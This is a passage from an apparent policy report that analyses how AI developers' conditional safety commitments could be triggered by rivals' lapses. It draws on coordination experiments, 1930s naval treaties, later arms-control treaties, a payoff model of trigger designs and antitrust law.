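However, following the lowest contributor need not be disastrous if nobody can lower their contribution. In *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game* (Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues, 2001), groups of five students could adjust their contributions continuously during a 90-second round. Players in some groups could raise or lower their contributions, while those in other groups could only raise them, so each increase was a commitment.

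Over ten rounds, contributions fell in the groups that could reverse their decisions but stayed fairly stable in the groups that could not. The overall difference was too small to be statistically significant with only five groups of each kind.

In a second experiment, with 100 students, some players could see only the lowest current contribution in their group, and others only the highest. Kurzban and colleagues reasoned that players who saw only the lowest would know that nobody was giving less, and would not see how much they could gain by exploiting a generous player. If each player gave slightly more than the lowest contribution, the whole group's contributions would rise in small steps. Most players were willing to give as much as the lowest contributor or slightly more.

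OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival it is responding to resembles giving slightly more than the lowest contributor. In the experiment, this could raise contributions because they started at zero and could only go up. OpenAI's clause applies when safeguards are being relaxed, so the same habit would slow the decline but not reverse it.

### Promises that bind the others too

Kurzban and colleagues also describe earlier experiments by Chen and Komorita, in which players pledged part of their money before contributing. In one version, a pledge bound everyone in the group to the same amount, and contributions reached as much as 73% of the players' money. Contributions were 36% in another version, where a pledge bound only the player who made it.

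People were therefore about twice as generous when their promise could not leave them contributing more than the rest. This supports conditional promises in general, since a developer may promise more if it knows it will not have to continue alone. It also favours strict conditions. A developer whose clause tolerates one lapse must maintain its safeguards while a rival does not, which puts it partly in the position of the players whose pledges bound only themselves.

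In the experiments, strict rules therefore discourage people who doubt that everyone else will cooperate, while tolerant rules discourage people who dislike being exploited. Which effect matters more for developers depends on whether they mostly fear that a rival will fail by accident or take advantage of them.

### How groups avoid collapse

Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is likely to be the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. They argue that the original experiments, which gave the impression that groups usually fail, made coordination unusually difficult. Players do better when effort costs them little money, when they can move in small steps, and when they have many rounds to experiment without losing much. Seeing everyone's choices also seems to help small groups, although it made little difference to the large groups in the original experiments.

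In several experiments, groups also reached the best outcome more quickly and more often when players could send free messages such as "I intend to play 7". The original experiments allowed no communication, whereas AI developers publish their policies and their executives speak in public. However, a promise to cooperate is more believable in these games than in an AI race, because a player who persuades the others to choose 7 wants to choose it too.

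Paying to take part can be even more effective. In a 1993 experiment, which Crawford's later paper describes, 18 people bid in each round for nine places in the median game. In all eight groups, they bid the price up to a level that players could recover only if everyone chose 7, and within three to five rounds everyone did so. By paying, players showed that they expected the others to cooperate. The auction also excluded the pessimists, which an industry cannot do.

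Groups can also learn to trust one another in an easier setting first. In an early trial for Cooper and Van Huyck's experiment, two groups of eight learned to cooperate in a long series of games played in pairs, but cooperation collapsed when they then played the minimum game together. In the full experiment, which mixed strict and forgiving rules, groups with the same training chose higher numbers than untrained ones, mainly under the strict rules.

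Other studies have been better at getting groups to cooperate in the minimum game itself. As Cooper and Van Huyck recount, Roberto Weber started with very small groups and added members gradually, and the larger groups continued to cooperate. Devetag and Ortmann add that newcomers had to know the group's history. In another experiment, practice in median games improved later play in minimum games, but practice in minimum games did not improve later play in median games. An industry might therefore do better to start with tolerant clauses and make them stricter once developers have seen one another comply.

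### From students to companies

The median game doesn't test the main objection to a multi-rival trigger, which is that a developer can profit by lapsing alone. In the game, if one player drops to 1 while everyone else chooses 7, that player's pay falls from $1.30 to −$0.50. But in the example of six developers, a developer that lapses alone gains 1.5 a round for as long as its rivals tolerate it. The game therefore shows that a tolerant rule can protect a group from doubt and mistakes, but not whether the rule can withstand a rival that profits from lapsing.

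The minimum game is a closer match for an industry with single-lapse triggers. A player who drops to 1 while everyone else chooses 7 also earns less, $0.70 instead of $1.30. A patient developer is in a similar position if its lapse would lead all its rivals to relax, because its later losses would exceed its immediate gain. Cooper and Van Huyck's results therefore represent the strict design more fairly than the tolerant one, and probably make tolerant clauses look better than they are.

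Six developers that deal with one another for years are better placed to coordinate than 16 silent students. They are more like the fixed pairs, and each can see which rival has lapsed. But in most of these experiments, the experimenter told players the lowest or median choice, and always accurately. Developers have to infer one another's safeguards from incomplete disclosures, so they may act on doubts that an accurate report would have removed.

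AI developers also have more at stake than the students in these experiments, and their decisions may be harder to reverse. A student in the minimum game could earn between about $6 and $35 in a two-hour session, and one who lowered their number could raise it again in the next round. A developer that stops protecting its model weights may be unable to undo the harm by restoring the protection later. This could make companies more careful than students, or quicker to relax their safeguards if they think a rival's lead will be permanent.

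Players in these games also gained nothing by finishing ahead of the others. A student who kept choosing 7 in the minimum game while others chose less gave up between 10 and 60 cents a round, but lost no customers to a competitor. In the simulated AI race discussed earlier, by contrast, falling behind drove players toward unsafe development.

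## What happened under treaties that let parties out when others broke ranks?

A navy that keeps to its limits while others build bigger ships can lose a war, whereas students in a laboratory lose only a few dollars by trusting the wrong people. In the 1930s, several governments accepted naval limits under treaties with written clauses that let them exceed those limits depending on what other powers built. The conditions in those clauses were met within a few years. These treaties and a few later ones are the closest record of how promises that depend on competitors' behavior have worked in practice.

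### The escalator clause of 1930

Under the London naval treaty of 1930, the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan agreed to limit their total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy stayed out of that part of the treaty, and Germany was not a party to any of it. Under Article 21, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, a party could exceed its limits if it thought that new construction by any outsider materially affected its security. It first had to tell the other two by how much and why, and they could then make a proportionate increase in the same class of ship.

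Contemporaries called this provision the escalator clause. A single lapse was enough to trigger it, and each party judged for itself whether one had occurred. If a party responded with an increase, the others were released too.

Britain was the first to use the escape clause. On 15 July 1936 it announced that it would keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its limit of 150,000. Time magazine blamed the navy Hitler was building in defiance of the Treaty of Versailles. The United States had the same destroyer limit as Britain, so it could also keep an extra 40,000 tons. Japan's limit was 105,500 tons, so it could keep about 28,000 extra. The State Department's *List of Papers*, a dated summary of American diplomatic correspondence, records what followed.

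| Date in 1936 | Power | What it announced |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Britain | 40,000 extra tons of destroyers |
| 14 August | United States | An increase in response to Britain's |
| 31 August | Japan | Extra destroyers and submarines |
| 24 December | Britain | Extra cruisers |
| 28 December | Japan | 15,598 extra tons of submarines, now formally under Article 21 |
| 29 December | United States and Japan | Extra cruisers in response to Britain's |
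| 30 December | United States | Extra submarines in response to Japan's |

Japan kept only 11,059 tons of extra destroyers and made up most of the difference with 15,598 tons of submarines, according to Papers Past's *OLD NAVAL VESSELS*, a newspaper report from that September. Washington objected that the British move gave Japan no right to more submarines. *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman* records that in December Washington accepted Japan as the "sole judge" of its own security needs, provided that Japan invoked Article 21 itself. Japan did so, and two days later the United States also claimed more submarines.

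The proportionate rule worked in one respect, since no response was larger than the increase that prompted it. But a new round of increases and responses began when Japan moved to another class of ship. A developer could similarly switch categories by responding to a rival's weaker misuse filters with weaker protection of its own model weights. OpenAI's clause only partly prevents this, because it limits an adjustment to the same area of capability but not to the same kind of safeguard.

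This chain did little harm. The ships were old, and the limits expired on 31 December anyway. Ambassador Bingham reported from London that British officials did not find the practical consequences of Japan's extra submarines very alarming (*The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State*).

### A gun limit that depended on one holdout

Japan refused to join the next treaty, which the United States, Britain and France signed in March 1936. The treaty limited the size of individual ships instead of total tonnage. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* barred battleships from exceeding 35,000 tons or carrying guns larger than 14 inches. But if any party to the Washington naval treaty of 1922 failed to accept the gun limit by 1 April 1937 at the latest, the limit would rise to 16 inches for everyone.

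According to the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*, Britain's ambassador was to tell Tokyo that the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Germany, the Soviet Union and several smaller naval powers had accepted the 14-inch limit, and that Japan had to decide whether to be the only one opposed. Japan did not accept, and the limit rose to 16 inches.

Japan's refusal alone had therefore relaxed a rule that every other major naval power was willing to keep. But the damage was limited because the drafters had chosen the fallback in advance. The other powers could not respond with 18-inch guns without breaking the treaty or invoking another clause.

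### How Japan's silence released the others

That other clause was Article 25. It applied if a power outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired even one ship above the limits. Each party could then depart from them as far as it thought its security required, but first it had to follow a procedure:

- It had to notify the other parties, stating exactly what it proposed to do and why.
- All the parties then had to consult and try to keep the departures to a minimum.
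- Three months after the first notification, every party was free to depart from the limits, unless they had agreed otherwise.

Suspicion of Japan was already strong. In December 1936, State Department correspondence from Tokyo reported that naval attachés there thought Japan might build a 50,000-ton battleship. By early 1938, British MPs were asking about rumours of 43,000-ton ships. The foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, said in parliament that on 5 February Britain, France and the United States had each told Japan they would resume their freedom of action unless it gave explicit assurances that the reports were unfounded (Hansard, 1938).

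A week later, Japan refused to give the information or to discuss future limits on ships and guns. Its ambassador in London then asked privately which assurances would make escalation unnecessary. *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* reported on 1 March that the British had asked Japan to state that it was not building, and did not intend to build, beyond the treaty limits, to give maximum figures for its ships and guns, and to warn of any change. The British offered to keep the figures secret, but the exchange produced no result.

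The three governments now had to decide whether the condition in Article 25 had been met. In *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, the American secretary of state, Hull (1938), admitted on 8 March that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship. The French could not confirm one either and warned their partners about the consequences of a first departure from the treaty.

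Washington lacked proof, so it relied on Japan's refusal to answer. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, Hull proposed telling the other parties that Japan's silence left them no alternative but to accept the reports. He still thought it would be legally safer to invoke another article, on changes of circumstance. He also warned that the United States might act alone if the talks dragged on.

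The United States gave formal notice on 31 March, and Britain also invoked the clause. France did not, and its foreign minister promised in *The French Minister for Foreign Affairs (Paul-Boncour) to the American Ambassador* that France would keep to the limits as long as no continental European power exceeded them.

Consultation then limited how far the parties relaxed the rules. In March the United States had wanted no upper limit. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State* reports that at a meeting in London on 12 April, the British argued that even a high limit was better than none, and the French feared that without one, continental navies would build more. On 3 May, Washington said it could accept a limit of 45,000 tons but nothing lower. Hull acknowledged that Washington had agreed to a limit largely because of the British arguments.

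The three governments signed a protocol on 30 June that raised the limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons and left the gun limit at 16 inches. Britain and Germany signed a similar one the same day, and Britain was seeking another with the Soviet Union. The navy minister, Duff Cooper, told parliament that 45,000 tons was more than Britain had wanted. He added that Britain did not intend to build above 40,000 tons for now and hoped other European powers would do the same (Hansard, 1938).

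### What the naval cases suggest about triggers

The suspicion was correct. Japan had laid down the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937, and at more than 60,000 tons it was far larger than the rumours suggested. But the three governments did not know this when they acted. Article 25 required an oversized ship, and they relied on Japan's refusal to deny that it was building one. An AI developer whose clause requires rigorous confirmation could face the same pressure to act without it when a rival will not answer questions about its safeguards. Drafters who want silence to count should say so in the clause, perhaps letting it justify a smaller relaxation than a proven lapse would.

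If Article 25 had required two outsiders to break the limit, Britain, France and the United States would have had trouble using it in 1938, although the condition had been met. Germany's *Bismarck* and Italy's *Littorio*, both under construction by then, also came out above 40,000 tons, while their governments claimed to respect the 35,000-ton limit. A trigger that requires several rivals to lapse needs evidence about each of them, so secrecy delays it more than a trigger that requires only one.

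Parties to the same treaty may care about different rivals. Japan's battleships threatened American and British interests in the Pacific, while France was more worried about Germany and Italy. The treaty allowed the United States, Britain and France to depart from its limits, but France applied its own narrower test for doing so, and the right to depart did not by itself set off a chain of departures.

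The threat of release did not restrain Japan either. Japan had left the naval talks because it could not get parity with Britain and the United States, and it was building ships that no likely response would match. Papers Past's *NAVY STRENGTH* reports that after the Americans gave notice, Japanese naval circles predicted that Japan would have to build bigger ships if others did, although the *Yamato* had already been under construction for five months. The clause let the others keep up but did not deter Japan, as in the earlier example of a developer that places little value on its rivals' safeguards.

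The new ceiling agreed in 1938 was in force for only about fourteen months before the war, too short a time to show whether a relaxed limit would have held. Bullitt (1939), in *The Ambassador in France (Bullitt) to the Secretary of State*, reported that Britain suspended the treaty on 3 September 1939 and that France followed on 10 September, citing a separate article on war.

### When a treaty has no clause of its own

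Most treaties lack an escalator clause, so general law decides what happens when one party breaks its promise. The main rules are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969. Article 60 concerns material breaches, meaning that a party repudiates the treaty without justification or violates a provision essential to its purpose. If one party to a multilateral treaty does this, Article 60(2) offers the others three responses:

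- All the other parties, acting unanimously, may suspend or end the treaty, either for the offender alone or for everyone.
- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender.
- Any other party may suspend its own obligations towards everyone, but only if the treaty is of a kind where one party's material breach radically changes every party's position.

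One breach is enough for each response, but only the third lets a party acting alone abandon its duties to those who still comply, and it does not apply to ordinary treaties. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafted the convention, gave disarmament treaties as its example of where it does apply, because a state that disarms while another secretly rearms may be in danger whatever the rest do.

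A developer deciding whether one rival's lapse should release it from its own safeguards faces much the same question, although company policies are not treaties. By this test, a single lapse should release it only if the lapse is serious enough to change every competitor's position, as a dominant rival's might be.

Suspending a treaty only toward the party that broke it is often the most attractive response, because it spares the parties that complied. It works for duties that a state owes to each partner separately, such as exchanging information. A developer can likewise stop sharing safety research with a rival that has relaxed its safeguards, but it cannot remove a misuse filter for that rival alone.

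The convention also makes an exception in Article 60(5), under which a breach does not allow states to suspend provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties, especially bans on reprisals. The people these provisions protect did not commit the breach. Much the same is true of the public when one developer lowers its safeguards in response to another's lapse.

Even a state with good grounds must normally give the other parties at least three months' notice before suspending a treaty, except in cases of special urgency. If another party objects, the states involved must look for a peaceful settlement.

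### Treaties that end when too few members remain

Some treaties end when membership falls below a stated number, which is closer to a rule of relaxing safeguards only when several rivals do. Such treaties are unusual. Treaties such as the Kyoto Protocol need a minimum number of members to take effect. But under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, unless a treaty says otherwise, it does not end merely because its membership later falls below that minimum.

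The best-known example is Article XV of the 1948 Genocide Convention, which ends the convention for all parties if withdrawals leave fewer than 16. Several other treaties have similar rules.

| Treaty | Parties needed to start | Ends if the number falls below |
|---|---|---|
| Genocide Convention (1948) | 20 | 16 |
| Convention on the Political Rights of Women (1953) | 6 | 6 |
| Convention on the Nationality of Married Women (1957) | 6 | 6 |
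| Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs (1961) | 40 | 40 |
| Vienna Convention on Road Traffic (1968) | 15 | 5, for twelve months in a row |

None of these five treaties has lost enough parties to end it, and there is no well-known case of a treaty ending this way. When the Genocide Convention had 20 parties, five withdrawals could have ended it. It now has about 150, so more than 130 would have to leave. A requirement that a fixed number of parties remain becomes easier to meet as membership grows, as in the earlier example of a seventh developer entering the industry.

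We can therefore learn almost nothing from these floors about how states behave when one more exit would release everyone. Most of the floors are also in treaties whose members do not compete. A government gains no advantage over its neighbours by denying women the vote, so it has little reason to watch the membership count or to leave because others have.

The road traffic convention ends only if its membership stays below five for twelve consecutive months, which gives states time to rejoin or recruit a replacement. A safeguard clause could similarly take effect only after two rivals have remained without safeguards for 60 days. A brief lapse or a false report would then be less likely to trigger it, but the developer would fall further behind while it waited.

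### Russia's exit from the treaty on conventional forces

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which NATO and Warsaw Pact members signed in 1990, limited tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. It also required members to exchange data and accept inspections. A party could withdraw on 150 days' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests. The only example in the text was a single other party building up forces outside the treaty's limits until they obviously threatened the balance in Europe.

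Russia suspended its participation in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in December 2007. It complained that NATO members had not ratified an updated version of the treaty, and they replied that Russia had not withdrawn its troops from Georgia and Moldova as promised. Each side could therefore claim that the other was the first to fall short of its commitments.

The NATO members stayed in the treaty and continued to meet their obligations to Russia for almost four years. In November 2011 the United States and its allies stopped providing Russia with treaty data and accepting its inspections, but they continued to apply the treaty among themselves and with the other parties. Waiting put them at little disadvantage, because most had far fewer weapons than the treaty allowed.

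Russia completed its withdrawal from the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe on 7 November 2023. The same day, the NATO members that belonged to the treaty announced that they would suspend it for as long as necessary, arguing that they could not remain bound while Russia was not. The American suspension took effect a month later. Belarus, Russia's ally, suspended the treaty in 2024.

The timing suggests that the NATO members were responding to Russia's exit as well as to the danger Russia posed. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, yet they kept the treaty in force among themselves for another 20 months. The allies decided together in response to one large member's exit, so this was not a cascade in which each exit prompted the next. They also chose suspension, which they can reverse without negotiating a new treaty.

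One lapse by a dominant party was enough to end the limits in practice, which fits a trigger that gives large rivals more weight. The allies also responded in stages. They first withheld information from the offender, and gave up their own obligations only when it left the treaty completely. A developer could do the same, starting with measures that affect only the rival that lapsed.

### The exits from the landmine ban

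The Ottawa convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel landmines. Russia never joined, so its large-scale use of mines after invading Ukraine did not breach the treaty.

On 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, citing the increased military threat from Russia and Belarus. Finland announced two weeks later that it planned to leave too. All five parliaments approved the withdrawals, and the governments gave the six months' notice that the convention requires. The three Baltic states left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February.

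A common threat largely explains these withdrawals. All five countries border Russia, and each had reason to want mines whether or not the others left. Finland was already reviewing its membership before the four ministers made their announcement. The withdrawals also did not spread to the rest of the convention's more than 160 members.

The countries still affected one another. By announcing their decision together, the four ministers shared the criticism that the first country to leave would have faced alone, and they may have made it easier for Finland to leave. But Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed, so neither the threat nor the example of neighbours was enough to make a country leave.

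The dates alone don't show which of the two explanations is right, because governments responding to the same danger will often act within weeks of one another. The same problem would arise if three AI developers weakened their safeguards in the same month during a shock that affected them all, such as a price war.

The convention also has an unusual rule that if a country is at war when its six months' notice ends, it remains bound until the war is over. The drafters wanted to stop countries from leaving just when their armies would be most tempted to use mines. Ukraine was at war and could not leave in time, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention, which the text does not provide for. A safeguard clause could likewise forbid a developer to relax its safeguards during a crisis, but a developer that felt its survival was at stake might look for a similar way around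 the rule.

### How companies differ from states

Members of the conventional forces treaty could check on one another by sending inspectors to count tanks at bases and by using satellites to spot large troop movements. No inspector currently has the right to enter every frontier developer's offices and check its monitoring or the security of its model weights. AI companies are closer to the navies of the 1930s, which had to rely on declarations, rumours and attachés' reports. The naval treaties are therefore the better guide to disputes over evidence, even though they are much older.

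AI companies can also change course faster than navies could. A battleship took years to build, and the 1936 treaty required parties to share a ship's details at least four months before laying its keel. A developer can switch off a filter in an afternoon, and neither OpenAI's clause nor California's law requires it to wait before doing so.

| Arrangement | Delay before a party may relax or leave |
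|---|---|
| Naval treaty of 1936, Article 25 | 3 months |
| Treaty on conventional forces | 150 days |
| Ottawa convention | 6 months, longer in wartime |
| OpenAI's clause | None |

The waiting period in 1938 gave Britain and France time to persuade the United States to accept a limit. Companies could use a delay in the same way, but a delay as long as the treaties required could use up a frontier developer's entire lead. A notice period of two to four weeks would use up much less of that lead and still give rivals, regulators and employees a chance to object before the developer relaxed its safeguards.

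Companies may also find it harder to hold such talks. The naval powers were governments, and they openly negotiated a common ceiling of 45,000 tons. Competing companies that agreed on how far each would lower its safeguards could break competition law, so they might need a government or another outside body to convene the talks.

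## How do the designs compare on the same cases, and could rivals adopt one together?

Competing developers would have to choose a trigger before they could agree to adopt it. This section compares the candidates using the invented industry from the earlier discussion of compute shares. A holds 30% of frontier compute, B 25%, C 20%, D 12%, E 8% and F 5%. C is the developer with the clause.

### Six designs and six cases

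C's clause could release it once one of these conditions is met:

- any one rival has lapsed
- any two rivals have lapsed
- a majority of its rivals, three of the five, have lapsed
- the lapsed rivals hold at least 40% of frontier compute
- at least two rivals have lapsed and together hold at least 40%
- the largest rival has lapsed, or any two of the others have

The table shows whether each design releases C.

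| Design | F, the smallest, lapses | A, the largest, lapses | E and F lapse | One lapse is falsely reported | A common shock takes three | An unlisted company releases a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Any two | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| 40% of compute | No | No | No | No | Usually | No |
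| Two rivals and 40% | No | No | No | No | Usually | No |
| Largest, or two others | No | Yes | Yes | Only if the report is about A | Yes | No |

The two designs with a 40% threshold produce the same results because none of C's rivals holds 40% alone. Requiring at least two rivals would matter only if one rival reached 40% by growing or merging. If A bought D, the combined company would hold 42%, and its lapse would release C under the plain 40% design but not under the one that also requires two rivals.

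"Usually" means in eight of the ten combinations of three rivals. The exceptions are B, E and F (38%) and D, E and F (25%).

None of the six designs responds to the unlisted company, because they all count only listed rivals. If C counted that company as one more lapse, only the first design would release C. A clause about misuse filters therefore needs the separate condition, described earlier, on dangerous models.

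### Relaxing too early and holding too long

C can make two kinds of mistake. It can relax its safeguards while enough developers still keep theirs to make the effort worthwhile, or it can hold on after the group of keepers has become too weak. To tell these apart, we can adapt the earlier payoff model so that size matters. Suppose that each developer's contribution to safety, and the competitive harm it does by lapsing, are proportional to its compute. If the lapsed rivals hold a share *L* of frontier compute, a keeper gets

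6*a*(1 − *L*) − *c* − 6*dL*

per round. Here *a* is the benefit from a keeper of average size, *c* is the cost of safeguards, and *d* is what a keeper loses to a lapsed rival of average size. Everyone gets 0 after a general collapse, so C is better off holding as long as

*L* < (6*a* − *c*) / (6(*a* + *d*)).

With *a* = 1 and *c* = 2.5, as before, and *d* = 0, the group stops being viable when the lapsed rivals hold 58% of compute. That threshold falls to 39% if *d* is 0.5 and 29% if *d* is 1.

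The next table assumes that each rival has an independent 10% chance of lapsing in a year. The first figure in each cell is the chance that C relaxes needlessly. The second is the chance that C is still bound at the end of the year even though the group is no longer viable.

| Design | *d* = 0 | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 41% / 0 | 39% / 0 | 29% / 0 |
| Any two | 7.9% / 0 | 6.0% / 0 | 2.3% / 6.6% |
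| Majority | 0.6% / 0 | 0.2% / 1.5% | 0.1% / 12% |
| 40%, with or without a minimum of two | 1.9% / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 10% |
| Largest, or two others | 14% / 0 | 13% / 0 | 2.3% / 0 |

The 40% design makes no mistakes when *d* is 0.5, but only because its threshold happens to be close to the limit for that value. When *d* is 1, A's lapse alone makes the group unviable, so every design that ignores a lone lapse by A, including the any-two design, keeps C's safeguards in place too long. The any-two design also relaxes them needlessly when two small rivals lapse, as E and F do in the third case.

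A single-lapse trigger never holds C too long, but it relaxes safeguards needlessly in more than a quarter of years at all three values. Even for F, it would be right only if *d* exceeded 10.7, more than four times the cost of the safeguards.

C has kept its safeguards "too long" once C itself would be better off without them. The public may benefit from them well after that point, so a regulator would tolerate more of this kind of mistake than C would.

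### Which beliefs favour which design

If lapses are rare, requiring a second one before C is released prevents nearly all releases. At 2% a year per rival, a single-lapse trigger releases C in 9.6% of years and a two-lapse trigger in 0.4%, so a more complicated design could improve little on the two-lapse trigger. The any-two design therefore suits a developer that trusts most of its rivals, or one that cannot get reliable figures on compute. At 30% a year, two or more rivals lapse in 47% of years. To stay bound most of the time, C would then need a trigger set at a majority of rivals, which would release it in 16% of years, or at 40% of compute, which would release it in 20%.

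A majority trigger suits a developer that loses little by falling behind, but the trigger's advantage shrinks if rivals tend to lapse together. When rivals lapse independently, it releases C less than half as often as the 40% design. With the common shock from the earlier example, it releases C almost as often, in 3.8% of years compared with 4.4%.

When falling behind is very harmful, the choice depends on how much harm a needless relaxation could do. At a *d* of 1, the 40% design makes C keep its safeguards too long in about 10% of years, while the design based on the largest rival or two others relaxes them needlessly in 2.3%. The 40% design is then better only if a needless relaxation is at least 4.5 times as bad as keeping safeguards too long. That is more plausible for model weight security than for a testing period, which C can restore.

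### A sample clause and what is wrong with it

Suppose C chooses the design that requires two rivals and 40%, and applies it to its testing period:

> We will test every new frontier model for at least 60 days before release. We may shorten this period if at least two of the other five companies in the annex have lapsed and together hold at least 40% of the compute of all six. A company has lapsed if it had a testing period on 1 January 2027 and has since abandoned it. An independent auditor will publish the compute shares each January. We will return to 60 days when the lapsed companies' share falls below 40%.

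A could exploit this on the first day by dropping its testing period and releasing its models two months sooner than everyone else. C would have to keep its safeguards for as long as nobody joined A. C's board might tolerate this for half a year and then amend the policy. If rivals expect that, they will not rely on the 40% threshold, and C gains little from having published it.

Once A has lapsed, D's 12% is enough to bring the total to 42%. D could demand favours for staying, as Russia did before it ratified the Kyoto Protocol. C might also want D to lapse, and the clause doesn't stop C from encouraging it. C could at least promise not to count a lapse it had helped cause.

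The word "abandoned" is another weakness, because B could cut its testing from 60 days to five and truthfully say it still has a testing period. A numerical threshold would close this gap, for example by counting any company that tests for less than 30 days.

The clause's last sentence does the most harm if all six companies adopt the clause. After a collapse, each company sees that rivals with between 70% and 95% of the compute are still lapsed, so no company's clause requires it to be the first to return to 60 days. All six could keep their safeguards relaxed indefinitely, even if every one of them wanted to return. A better version would end all relaxations on a common date and allow a new one only if two companies with 40% of compute then failed to return.

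A complete clause would also set a notice period, specify who confirms a lapse, let C match only part of what its rivals dropped, and list safeguards that C may never relax.

Better wording does not solve the problem that arises when only A lapses. C could switch to the design that responds to the largest rival, but that design has a serious flaw when everyone uses it.

### When everyone uses the same trigger

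If C's rivals keep single-lapse triggers, C is released in 41% of years whichever of the six designs it uses, so it gains from a higher threshold only if they raise theirs too. The next table assumes that all six developers adopt the same design and that each has a 10% chance of lapsing unprompted.

| Design adopted by all six | Chance that all six lapse within a year |
|---|---|
| Any one | 47% |
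| Any two | 11% |
| Majority | 1.6% |
| 40%, with or without a minimum of two | 3.9% |
| Largest, or two others | 23% |

The last design does badly because A's largest rival is B. If B lapses, A may relax, and if A does, everyone else may too. Either A or B can therefore cause a collapse alone. If the clauses named A instead of referring to "the largest rival", B could no longer do this, and the chance of collapse would fall to 17%.

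A compute-share trigger can work even if some companies refuse to adopt it. Suppose A, B and C adopt the 40% design while D, E and F keep single-lapse triggers. If F lapses, D and E follow, but together they hold only 25% of compute, so A, B and C stay bound. If A lapses instead, D, E and F follow, the total reaches 55%, and B and C are released. The three largest developers could therefore adopt the design without the others. A lapse by a small company would not release them, but a lapse by one of the three could still release the other two.

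The rivals would also need a forum where they could agree on a design. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety information, has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Only four of them, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House accord. The other two signatories are xAI and Nvidia, which is mainly a chipmaker. Neither group includes a Chinese developer.

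### Coordinated pausing, which works in the other direction

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme in which one developer's test results change what all the others must do. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Whenever a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and pauses work on similar models. The other developers are told, and they also pause work on similar models, restrict access to any they have already released, and hold back related research. Work resumes only when the developers have analysed the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

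Under Alaga and Schuett's design, a single failed test is enough to pause every developer. A threshold of one makes sense for pausing because the industry loses only some time if the test was wrong, whereas a false report under a single-lapse trigger would lead developers to relax their safeguards. Alaga and Schuett still worry about false alarms because a pause is intrusive. They want a high bar for what counts as a failure, but not so high that dangerous models pass.

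The two mechanisms could work together. A coordinated pause needs a rule for what happens when a developer refuses to stop, and a multi-rival trigger provides one. The other developers could promise to keep pausing until a second developer refused.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their scheme, and each has a counterpart for a shared trigger.

| Version | Coordinated pausing | A shared trigger |
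|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Each developer publishes its own clause |
| Agreement | Developers jointly agree when to pause | Developers jointly agree on the number or share |
| Common auditor | Each contracts with the same auditor, and one failure pauses all | Each contracts with the same auditor, which announces when the trigger is met |
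| Law | A statute requires testing and pausing | A statute sets the safeguards and any exception |

The more binding versions would align developers' thresholds more closely, but they carry more legal risk unless a statute requires them.

### Whether competitors may agree on a trigger

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without considering the reasons for them. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a joint pause the same way, because competitors would be promising one another not to develop or release products.

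A shared trigger contains a promise of the same kind. If six developers agree to keep a 60-day testing period until two of them lapse, they have agreed to delay their products. The exception for lapses is less suspicious because it lets competition resume. But requiring more lapses keeps the restraint in place for longer, so a higher threshold could make the agreement look worse to a court, even though it protects against cascades. Developers that also agreed how far to lower their safeguards would be making a second agreement, about the quality of what they sell.

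Even under the rule of reason, a court may strike down such a pact despite its good motives. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence. Felstead concedes that a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause aimed at catastrophic risks. A company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, class actions and suits by state attorneys general, who need not follow federal policy.

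Verification and penalties make a pact more likely to hold, but they also help a plaintiff prove that the pact existed. Using a common auditor is easier to defend, in Felstead's view, but it still works like a joint restraint if one company's failed test stops another company's product.

Fear of antitrust law already limits what AI companies discuss with each other. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), members of the Frontier Model Forum have talked cautiously about how to identify distillation of their models by Chinese companies, but not about how to counter it. The federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024, which added to the uncertainty about what the law allows.

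### The exemption proposed in 2026

A bill now before Congress would remove part of this risk. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in the Senate on 23 July, and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced a companion bill in the House the same day. It would let companies agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI if their only purpose was to reduce listed security risks. These include loss of human control over AI and help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department first and, if sued, prove they acted in good faith.

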